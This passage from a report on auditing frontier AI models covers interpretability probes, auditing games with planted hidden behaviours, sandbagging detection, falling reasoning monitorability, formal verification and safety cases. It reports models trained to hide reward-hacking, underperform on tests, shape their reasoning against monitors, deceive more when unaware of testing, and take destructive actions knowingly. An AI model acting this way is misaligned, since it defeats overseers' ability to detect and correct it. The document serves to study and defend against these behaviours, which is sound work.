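The result doesn't directly measure how often the deployed model refuses, which is what Claim A is about, but it helps show how much a failure would matter. If the copy still gives useless answers after competent fine-tuning, a rare failure of the deployed model is probably less dangerous. The auditor also has to consider whether the training revealed an ability or taught it, since ten thousand examples might teach a model chemistry, while a single example probably wouldn't teach it much.

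### Reading representations

Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes while it handles a request. The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that detects one concept. Researchers collect activations from, say, honest and deceptive answers, and fit a weight to each activation so that the total separates the two groups. A toy probe with three activations *a* and three fitted weights *w* gives:

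score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ = (1 × 0.2) + (−2 × −1.0) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 2.4

If the threshold is 1, the probe flags this answer as deceptive. A real probe uses thousands of activations. It may also have learned something that merely accompanied deception in the examples, such as a writing style.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often label these features, and the researcher does not have to choose a concept beforehand. In steering, researchers add a pattern to the activations or remove one, then check whether the model's behaviour changes. This can show that the pattern affects what the model does, whereas a probe finds only a correlation.

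Casper and colleagues give an example of how probing a model's activations could help show that it lacks a behavior. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. If no probe can recover a user's politics from the activations, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to those politics. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the auditor searched for a probe, since a better one might succeed.

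### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can check these methods by planting a flaw in a model and testing whether people who do not know about the flaw can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective. The experiment included no harmless model, so it could not measure how often teams would wrongly report a flaw in one.

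Human teams can play such a game only once. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that attempted the same challenge with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It found the objective in only about 13% of runs under standard settings.

AuditBench uses the same approach on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

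| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model prompts the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, which seems to count against Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty performed worst, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

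Results for individual cases were more mixed. One group of models argued against AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which highlighted features related to AI governance. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. No white-box tool helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent discovered that behavior in 14 or 15 runs by having the models write users' messages.

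Some of the failures came from how the agent used its tools. With one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder displayed relevant features, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might do better, so AuditBench is weak evidence about what a skilled investigator could achieve with white-box access. The three best tools all require control over the format of the conversation, which ordinary users of a chat app don't have. An auditor needs the developer's permission for that control, even if she never sees the weights.

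### The sandbagging game

AuditBench includes no harmless models, so it doesn't penalise investigators for suspecting every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which AISI and its partners did include some. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test of ability. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of these odd habits that might arouse suspicion.

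A blue team of three or four people spent 160 person-hours on the five models without permission to train them, and classified one correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it considered fit to deploy was a sandbagger. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

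Fine-tuning was still the most useful method. Training on a single correct test answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The team did not have time to try this on every test, and Taylor and colleagues think doing so could have caught the second sandbagging model. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging, even when nobody can tell whether a model was doing it.

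Probes correctly detected deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the blue team did not trust them enough to rely on them. The red team was not allowed to train its models against white-box detectors, to simulate auditors keeping their detectors secret. An auditor who plans to use probes should likewise keep them out of the developer's training, so that models cannot be trained to evade them.

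Anthropic had better results with an easier problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide, so the result shows only that the audit can catch a model that makes little effort to do so.

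### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers can score an audit of a planted flaw because they know what the flaw is, but natural flaws may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a flaw that develops gradually in ordinary training may be spread more widely. On the other hand, the red team in the sandbagging game deliberately tried to fool investigators. A model that developed the same habit naturally might reveal it in its written reasoning, though it might also adapt when somebody tried to draw out its abilities.

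An auditor therefore cannot carry a detection rate over from these games to a real model. A miss does at least prove that a method can fail, and the rates give a rough idea of how much a clean result might be worth. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. Her methods would find it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

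(0.1 × 0.42) ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045

A clean result lowers the auditor's suspicion from 10% to 4.5%. On AuditBench's hardest group of models, the average success rate was only 22%, and at that rate a clean result would lower her suspicion only to 8%. False alarms would make the drop even smaller.

### Written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the easiest ways to examine more than its answers, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that this reasoning had become less informative. OpenAI measures monitorability, which is how well a second model can determine what the first one did from the material it is given. When given only the reasoning, the second model did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths.

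Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when it wrote more. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage that way may have grown about tenfold.

OpenAI also tested how well models can follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so to mislead an auditor. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In sabotage tests where OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, a specialised monitor that saw both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly every successful attempt.

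OpenAI compared checkpoints and found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The cause is unclear, though the company is quite confident that changes in the model's architecture were not responsible. Several safety experts still worry about the architecture, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. The experts worry more about later models than about Astra, because companies could take the technique so far that nobody can follow the models' reasoning.

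OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading what a model writes. That seems right, although the results of AuditBench and the sandbagging game suggest that the alternatives are not ready to replace reading its output.

### Interpretability in system cards

Developers already use interpretability as evidence in their reports. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, more training on the rules would probably not be enough to prevent such actions.

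An earlier result bears more directly on Claim A. According to AllThings.How, Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representations of being tested and found that deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in previous models. Anthropic released the model before it had fully explained this result. Fewer than 1% of the transcripts in its main behavioural audit mentioned evaluation, so reading them would not have revealed the effect.

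Outsiders have trouble judging such findings because the company chooses the method and reports the result. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that the AI evaluators came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions. The critique concludes that Anthropic was more confident in some verdicts than its methods justified, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

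Events outside the laboratory can still matter more than any of this analysis. In its September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" rather than "very low". The company had discussed the change in its August risk report and attributed it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Inspecting internals for Claim A

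None of these methods can measure a failure rate of one in 1,000, so the auditor still needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Inspection can help her decide whether the result applies to customers. She could find the internal pattern that distinguishes tests from real use, suppress it, and send the 3,000 requests again. Because any interference might damage the refusals, she should also repeat the test with a random change of the same size. Suppose she gets these results:

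| Condition | Failures in 3,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Normal model | 0 |
| Random change to the activations | 1 |
| Test recognition suppressed | 12 |

The first row alone would support Claim A. The third row suggests that the model refuses more reliably when it recognises a test, so she should not present the 0.1% limit as applying to real use. She also should not report 12 in 3,000 as the true rate, because no customer uses the altered model. If all three rows showed no failures, there would be less reason to suspect that recognising the test made the model refuse more reliably, though she might have suppressed the wrong pattern.

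This experiment needs white-box access, which auditors get only at AAL-3, or a developer willing to run the auditor's code on its own servers. At AAL-2, the auditor can still use word probabilities to find doubtful refusals, read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised a test, and ask the developer to search its training data for her requests. If the search finds 200 of her 3,000 requests, she should replace them with new ones.

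## Formal analysis of models and of the software around them

An auditor who has sent a model 3,000 requests without a failure still cannot be sure how it would respond to an untested one. A proof can cover untested inputs if they belong to a set the analyst has defined. It needs a mathematical description of the system, a property written in the same mathematics, and a checker (a person or program that confirms every step). A neural network is already a formula, so describing it takes almost no extra work. Writing the property is difficult, and a proof takes a lot of work.

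### A network small enough to prove by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons and one output:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose that an output above 1 would be dangerous. The property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.

The quickest method, the interval method, works out a range for each quantity in turn. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same reasoning puts *h*₂ between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to be useful. *h*₁ reaches 1 only when *x*₂ is 0, and *h*₂ reaches 1 only when *x*₂ is 1, so they can't both be 1 at the same time. The method misses this because it calculates each neuron's range as if the two had separate inputs.

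Splitting the problem into cases solves it. Each neuron is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero.

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Formula for *y* | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) = 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| Off | On | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

No other case exists, so *y* is at most 1 for every input.

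Most leading tools start with something between these two methods. They replace each neuron with a straight line that lies on or above it. When *z* is between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2, so:

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 = *x*₁ + 1/2 ≤ 1.5

This is called linear bound propagation. It gives a tighter bound than the interval method because *x*₂ cancels out, but it still does not prove the property. An auditor who saw only the bound of 1.5 could not tell whether the network was dangerous or the method was too crude.

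### The growth in cases

Two neurons give four cases, and each extra neuron doubles the number. Each network in ACAS Xu, a well-known set of test networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, has 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al.) describes the verification problem as NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast on every problem as problems grow.

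Practical verifiers avoid checking most of the cases. They compute a linear bound first and split a neuron into on and off cases only if the bound is too loose. When a bound settles one branch, they can skip every case inside it. Neurons that stay on, or stay off, for every input in the set need no splitting. A small set of inputs leaves fewer neurons undecided, which is one reason so many published proofs cover only slight changes to a single image.

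### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have held an annual competition for neural network verifiers since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 programs. In each task, a program has a limited time to prove that a network has a given property or to find an input that violates that property. Programs gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

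α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, won the competition. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It had also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The success rate is less impressive given what the tasks involve:

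| Task set | Parameters in each network | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | About 4,000 | A classifier gives the right label throughout a region that represents similar sentences |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The network's advice to the pilot satisfies set rules over ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of a small image stays the same when every pixel value may change by 1/255 |
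| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | The label of an image survives small changes |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The largest network was the same in 2025. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had more than 1,000 times as many parameters, at 175 billion. Size is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to analyse, since the effect of changing one pixel of a large network's input may be easier to analyse than the effect of changing every pixel of a small network's input.

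The safeNLP tasks come closest to Claim A. They use two small classifiers, one for questions about whether a chatbot is human and one for medical queries. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The researchers generate paraphrases of a sentence and find the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them. The task is to prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in that box. A developer could use such a classifier to screen requests, but the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and an attacker may find a paraphrase that falls outside the box.

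Some developers train networks to be easier to verify. In one image task, a network trained this way labelled 85% of pictures correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% of pictures that the label was correct and would stay the same under small changes to the picture. It ran out of time on 14%, even with about 17 minutes for each picture.

The verifiers make mistakes too. NeuralSAT, which placed second in 2025, gave 94 answers in 2026 that the organisers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck placed second in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but an auditor might reasonably hesitate to rely on a verifier that an AI system wrote. A long-term goal of the competition is to have every verifier print its proof, so that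 a separate and much simpler program can check it. The table of four cases above is a proof of this kind, which a reader can check without knowing who wrote it.

Many verifiers also use exact arithmetic, while the computers that run the networks round numbers. An output that the proof places just within the safe limit may therefore exceed it on a particular chip.

### Proofs about transformers

Language models are transformers, which contain a component called attention. Each attention head compares a "query" from the current word with a "key" from each word it has access to, and the resulting scores determine how much information it takes from each. The comparison multiplies two quantities that can both vary, and simple methods give loose bounds on such products. For example, if the query and the key are both the same number *t*, between −1 and 1, their product is *t*² and cannot be negative.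 The interval method treats them as independent, so it gives a lower bound of −1.

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) proves that finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard when the query varies, even with only two words. If the query is fixed, or if words can change only to alternatives on a list, a computer can find the worst case efficiently. Ataei also developed a method for the harder case and tested it on every head of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The method's bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from linear bound propagation. But each result covers only one of the model's 144 heads and none of its other components.

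*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that the next word predicted by the whole of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change very slightly. Some certificates were wrong. The researchers removed the errors by raising a safety multiplier from 1.5 to 2, which lowered the share of cases they could certify from 54% to 40% at one size of change. If they chose the multiplier because no errors then appeared in tests, the certificates still depend partly on testing.

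Neither result comes close to proving Claim A. An attacker who rewords a request changes whole words, which changes the numbers by much more than these methods allow. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers still lack an adequate mathematical description of how changes to a text relate to its meaning. The paper nevertheless expresses optimism that verifiers will eventually handle individual properties of models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead relates transformers to automata, simpler machines that mathematicians understand well. This may help predict what a type of model can compute, but a proof about one model's refusals would need much more.

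### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing does not require analysing the network's internals. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each separately, runs the network on them and takes a majority vote of the outputs. If a change to the input is much smaller than the noise, the noisy copies made before and after the change are nearly alike, so the share of votes for each output can change only slightly.

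Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the network gives the winning answer on a share *p* of noisy copies. The vote cannot change for any alteration of the input shorter than:

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. The user has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

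The formula works for a network of any size. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues applied it to a full-sized image classifier, using 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and certified correct answers for 49% of pictures against any change of length up to 0.5. The guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so customers would have to use that vote too, which would make a chatbot far too expensive.

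A little noise can't be added to a word in the same way, but in 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a related method for text, which erases parts of a request and runs a safety filter on what remains. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a dangerous request to confuse the filter. The defender checks the full request, then the request without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so the attack is certain to fail if the filter recognises that version as dangerous.

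This guarantee covers an open-ended set of attacks and doesn't require access to the weights. But if the attacker can insert 20 tokens anywhere in a request, bringing its length to 120 tokens, the defender needs more than 10²² checks. The method also offers no guarantee against rewording, because a reworded request no longer contains the original. Cutting up harmless requests gives the filter more chances to raise a false alarm.

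### Compact proofs from interpretability

Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head, trained to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs to such a model, but a language model with GPT-2's vocabulary has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs.

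The researchers found that the transformers' attention to a number grew by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in its size. Each transformer then copied the number it attended to most, usually the largest. The researchers used this explanation to write proofs that did not require trying every input.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
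| Analyse the transformer's separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention works | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The transformers were 99.92% accurate regardless of which proof was used. The shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy because the explanation is only approximate, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose ten unexplained parts can each shift a result by 0.1. Their effects usually partly cancel, giving a total shift of about 0.3, but the proof must allow for 1.0. In a deep network, such allowances can grow until the bound guarantees nothing.

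A compact proof has the right form for Claim A because it bounds how often a model succeeds over a stated set of inputs, whereas most other proofs about networks concern slight changes to one input. Writing a compact proof by hand for each model would take far too long. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, could in principle automate the process. The researchers tried this on models that write simple stories, mainly one with 33 million parameters. They got meaningful bounds for single layers but not for a whole model, and they say the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

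### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a more ambitious programme. A guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of breaking a safety specification. The guarantee depends on a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, and on a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in that world. Dalrymple and colleagues grade the three parts separately, on scales that run roughly as follows:

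| Part | Low levels | High levels | What Claim A would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, or a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models checked by experts, or models proved consistent with physics | A description of which requests people send and what they could do with the answers |
| Safety specification | None, or one left implicit in human ratings | An exact statement, at the extreme covering everything people want | A rule that sorts every answer into dangerous or harmless |
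| Verifier | No guarantee, or a set of tests | A proof, or a proven limit on the probability of a violation | A proof that the model fails at most once in 1,000 requests |

Grading the proof and the specification separately is a good idea, because a perfect proof about a poor specification may be of little use. Separate grades avoid the problem Windows 2000 had with its single numerical grade.

The main objection is that nobody can write an exact specification of "harmful", because the same answer can be harmless to give a medical student and dangerous to give a poisoner. To predict the difference, a world model would have to include the person reading the answer. Describing a property as "proved" may also make people less careful about whatever the specification leaves out.

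One reply is that the specification does not have to cover every harm. A company that makes DNA to order could require that an AI system never submit a sequence from a list of known pathogens, which a program can check exactly. The check would miss a new pathogen or a sequence split between two orders, but it would rule out one kind of serious accident. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows several specifications at once, and a world model that errs on the side of caution instead of predicting everything.

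Another reply is to let a trained classifier stand in for the definition. A programmer could prove that the system never releases an answer the classifier flags, because ordinary code does the blocking. The proof says nothing about answers that the classifier misses, so an auditor has to measure those. Suppose that the invented developer's model answers 5% of dangerous requests when it has no filter, and the classifier misses 4% of those answers:

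0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002

The system would fail twice in 1,000 requests, double what Claim A allows, even though the blocking code is provably correct. To meet Claim A, the classifier would have to miss no more than 2%.

The objection therefore seems right about Claim A as a whole, but it is much weaker when applied to limits on what a system can do, such as which files it can open or which addresses it can contact. Engineers can state those limits exactly, and they write the software that enforces them.

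### Proving Claim C

Claim C is about permissions, so an auditor can state it as a property of the rules that control the weight store. Suppose the approved list contains three accounts: Ana, Ben and backup-prod. The access policy has two rules:

1. Ana and Ben may read the weight store.
2. Any account whose name begins with "backup-" may read it.

The auditor checks the claim with a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for an account that the rules allow but that is not on the approved list, and it returns "backup-test". That account may not exist yet, in which case trying to log in with every account the company has would not have revealed the problem.

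The developer changes the second rule to name backup-prod alone. The solver now finds no such account, because the first rule can give access only to Ana and Ben, the second only to backup-prod, and all three are on the list.

People can also reach the store indirectly. If Carla in the support team can reset Ben's password, she can log in as Ben. The auditor draws an arrow from each account to everything it can read, change or take over, and has a program follow the arrows. Claim C holds only if no path leads from an account outside the list to the weight store. Here the claim is false, because a path leads from Carla to Ben to the store. Real policies have thousands of rules and accounts, but a computer can usually follow the paths quickly.

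This kind of analysis is already routine. Amazon's cloud business built Zelkova, a tool that translates customers' access policies into logic and uses a solver to check, for example, whether a stranger could read a storage folder. In 2022, Amazon said it was running a billion solver queries a day. A developer that stores its weights with a large cloud provider may therefore be able to get much of the proof for Claim C from existing tools.

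The proof still depends on several assumptions, which the auditor has to check by testing and inspection:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The rules she analysed are the rules in force | An engineer changes one the next day |
| The storage software enforces the rules as written | It has a bug |
| Her map includes every route to the weights | Someone left a second copy on a test server |
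| The operating system and hardware keep programs apart | A program reads another's memory |

The developer can deal with the first problem by running the analysis automatically before every change to the rules. This does not prevent theft with a stolen password. A thief who logs in as Ana is using an approved account, so Claim C stays true even as the thief steals the weights.

### The seL4 kernel

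Proof can also support the assumption about the operating system. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that the code of a small kernel, seL4, does exactly what its specification requires. Researchers later proved that the specification enforces isolation between programs, and extended the correctness proof from the source code to the machine code that runs on the chip, so the seL4 proofs go further than even EAL7 requires.

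The seL4 kernel has held up well in practice. In an American military research programme, an unmanned helicopter's computer ran seL4. A team of professional hackers got control of one part of the computer but could not break out of it to reach the flight controls.

The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and its proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years. At the same rate, a kernel of 30 million lines, a conservative figure for Linux, would take about 70,000 person-years. AI systems may greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, and an auditor would not have to trust those systems, because a simple checker can confirm a proof from any source. For now, frontier developers mostly run their models on Linux and on complicated software for AI chips that nobody has verified. It would be more realistic to put a small verified program in front of the weight store and route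 every request through it.

Verified software can also fail because of the unverified code and hardware it depends on. In 2017, University of Washington researchers looked for bugs in three distributed systems that other teams had formally verified. They found 16, which they traced to false assumptions, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes, and they do not cover secrets that leak through timing. In 2018, the Spectre attacks showed that many common processors leaked data this way.

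### Proving which computation ran

In an audit of Claim A, the developer might show the auditor a stricter model than the one it sells. Cryptography and special hardware can help rule this out by establishing which computation took place, but they don't establish whether it was safe. A proof that the right model produced an output would be valid even if the output were a recipe for a poison.

For a proof of training, the developer saves versions of the model along the way, the order of the data and all the settings. An auditor picks some stretches between saved versions, repeats the training and compares the results. If the developer falsified one stretch in 1,000 and she repeats 50, she has a 5% chance of picking it. AI chips also round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so she has to accept small mismatches. Researchers have shown how to forge records that stay within the allowed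 difference.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to one set of weights. With each answer, it can prove that those weights produced that answer from that request, without revealing the weights. An auditor would get a proof with each test result and customers would get one with each answer, and both could check that the commitment was the same.

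The main obstacle is the computing time that proofs require. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, one machine could prove 3,000 test answers in about 31 days, which is feasible for an audit. Proving a million customer answers a day would require more than 10,000 machines running continuously. Newer systems are probably faster, but frontier models are also much larger. A developer could instead prove a random sample of customer answers, as long as it could not predict which ones the auditor would choose.

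Hardware attestation requires far fewer resources. The chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a report of the software it has loaded. If the report covers the program that loads the model, and that program checks the fingerprint of the weights, the auditor can confirm which model is running.

| Method | Published cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of training by repetition | The computing power for the repeated stretches | Research, with known forgeries |
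| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 15 minutes per training step for a network with 10 million parameters (2024) | Research on small networks |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters (2024) | Demonstrated on models below the frontier |
| Hardware attestation | Usually less than 7% slower on Nvidia's H100 chip (2024) | On sale |

Attestation requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and the machine's physical security. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which they put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that sign attestation reports and could then forge reports that looked genuine.

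This weakness is tolerable if the auditor is worried about outside hackers, who rarely get to open the servers. It is much more serious at AAL-4, where auditors assume that the developer will try to cheat. The developer often owns the machines or rents them from a close partner, so it may have all the time it needs to attach such a device. An auditor who suspects the developer would have to inspect and seal the servers before relying on the reports they sign.

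## Reporting the conclusion and keeping it valid

After auditing Claims A, B and C, an auditor may have 3,000 test answers, 400 access records and a proof about permissions. She then has to explain what they show together. Engineers often do this with a safety case, which divides a broad claim into claims narrow enough to support with evidence. It also lists the assumptions behind the argument and the doubts that remain.

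Apollo Research's study of whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company follows this pattern. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four sub-claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while working inside the company.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

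These depend on one another. If nobody could detect the reasoning behind subversion, a clean record inside the company would be weak evidence that no model had tried it.

### A short safety case for the three claims

Suppose the invented developer's broad claim is that outsiders cannot get seriously dangerous help from its flagship model, either by asking for it or by stealing the weights. Claims A, B and C then become sub-claims:

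| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model refuses at least 999 in 1,000 dangerous requests | 3,000 random requests without a failure | Customers get the tested version, and the model doesn't refuse more often when it recognises a test | A separate search found three wordings that work |
| B: managers approved every grant of access | Approvals compared with 400 recorded grants | The log includes every grant | 15 grants have no proof of approval |
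| C: only listed accounts can reach the weight store | A proof about the access rules | The rules she analysed are in force, and she knows every route to the store | A thief could use an approved person's password |

Writing the argument down can expose gaps. Even if all three sub-claims are true, an approved employee could sell a copy of the weights, and a patient attacker could find a request that works. To support the broad claim, the developer would need further sub-claims about monitoring its staff and closing abusive accounts.

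A proof of Claim C cannot make up for weak evidence on Claim A, because a locked weight store does nothing to stop a customer from typing a dangerous request. The arithmetic shows the same thing. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 60% chance that Claim A is true, a 95% chance for B and 99.9% for C. The chance that all three are true cannot be higher than 60%. It also cannot be lower than:

1 − (0.4 + 0.05 + 0.001) = 0.549

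A perfect proof of C would raise that lower limit from 54.9% to 55% and leave the upper limit at 60%. Better tests that raised her confidence in A to 90% would move the whole range to between 84.9% and 90%. A safety case should not average its parts, because averaging the three original figures would give 85%, well above the 60% upper limit. The same reasoning supports letting the worst stage set a maturity rating.

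### Drafting the opinion

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit reports share a standard structure, with the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. At AAL-1, the core of the invented audit's opinion might read:

> From 2 to 20 March, we sent 3,000 requests to version 4.2 of the flagship model with its normal filters. The model refused them all. Nothing we found suggests that Claim A is false. We read the access policy, a description of the weight store and 25 approval forms that the company chose. We also spoke to two managers. Nothing we found suggests that Claim B or Claim C is false, but we did not see the full list of grants or test the access rules. We took the company's word that customers use version 4.2. We did not examine the research model or the versions adapted for large customers. Our work could not have uncovered deliberate concealment.

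An AAL-2 opinion can make positive statements, but it needs more conditions:

> In our opinion, Claim A was true of version 4.2, with the instructions, tools and filters in Annex 2, from 1 March to 30 June. The model refused all 3,000 of our random requests. In a separate 200-hour search, we found three wordings that got past its refusals. We confirmed from ordinary customer accounts that customers were getting this version. We could not rule out that the model refuses more often when it recognises a test. We cannot confirm Claim B as written, because we found valid approvals for 385 of the 400 recorded grants and no proof either way for the other 15. In our opinion, Claim C was true on 30 June, except that the company did not let us search its experiment servers for other routes to the weight store. We assumed that nobody was actively deceiving us. At the company's request, we removed the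 names of storage systems from the public version, which does not affect our conclusions.

The test of 3,000 requests is the same in both drafts. The AAL-2 auditor can say more because she also checked which version customers use and gathered most of her other evidence herself.

Financial auditors have standard names for opinions that fall short of a clean one, and these suit AI audits fairly well:

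| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence supports the claim | She confirms all 400 approvals and the completeness of the log |
| Qualified | A limited problem or gap remains, which she describes | She finds no proof for 15 grants |
| Adverse | The evidence shows that the claim is false | She finds that a manager let in a contractor without approval |
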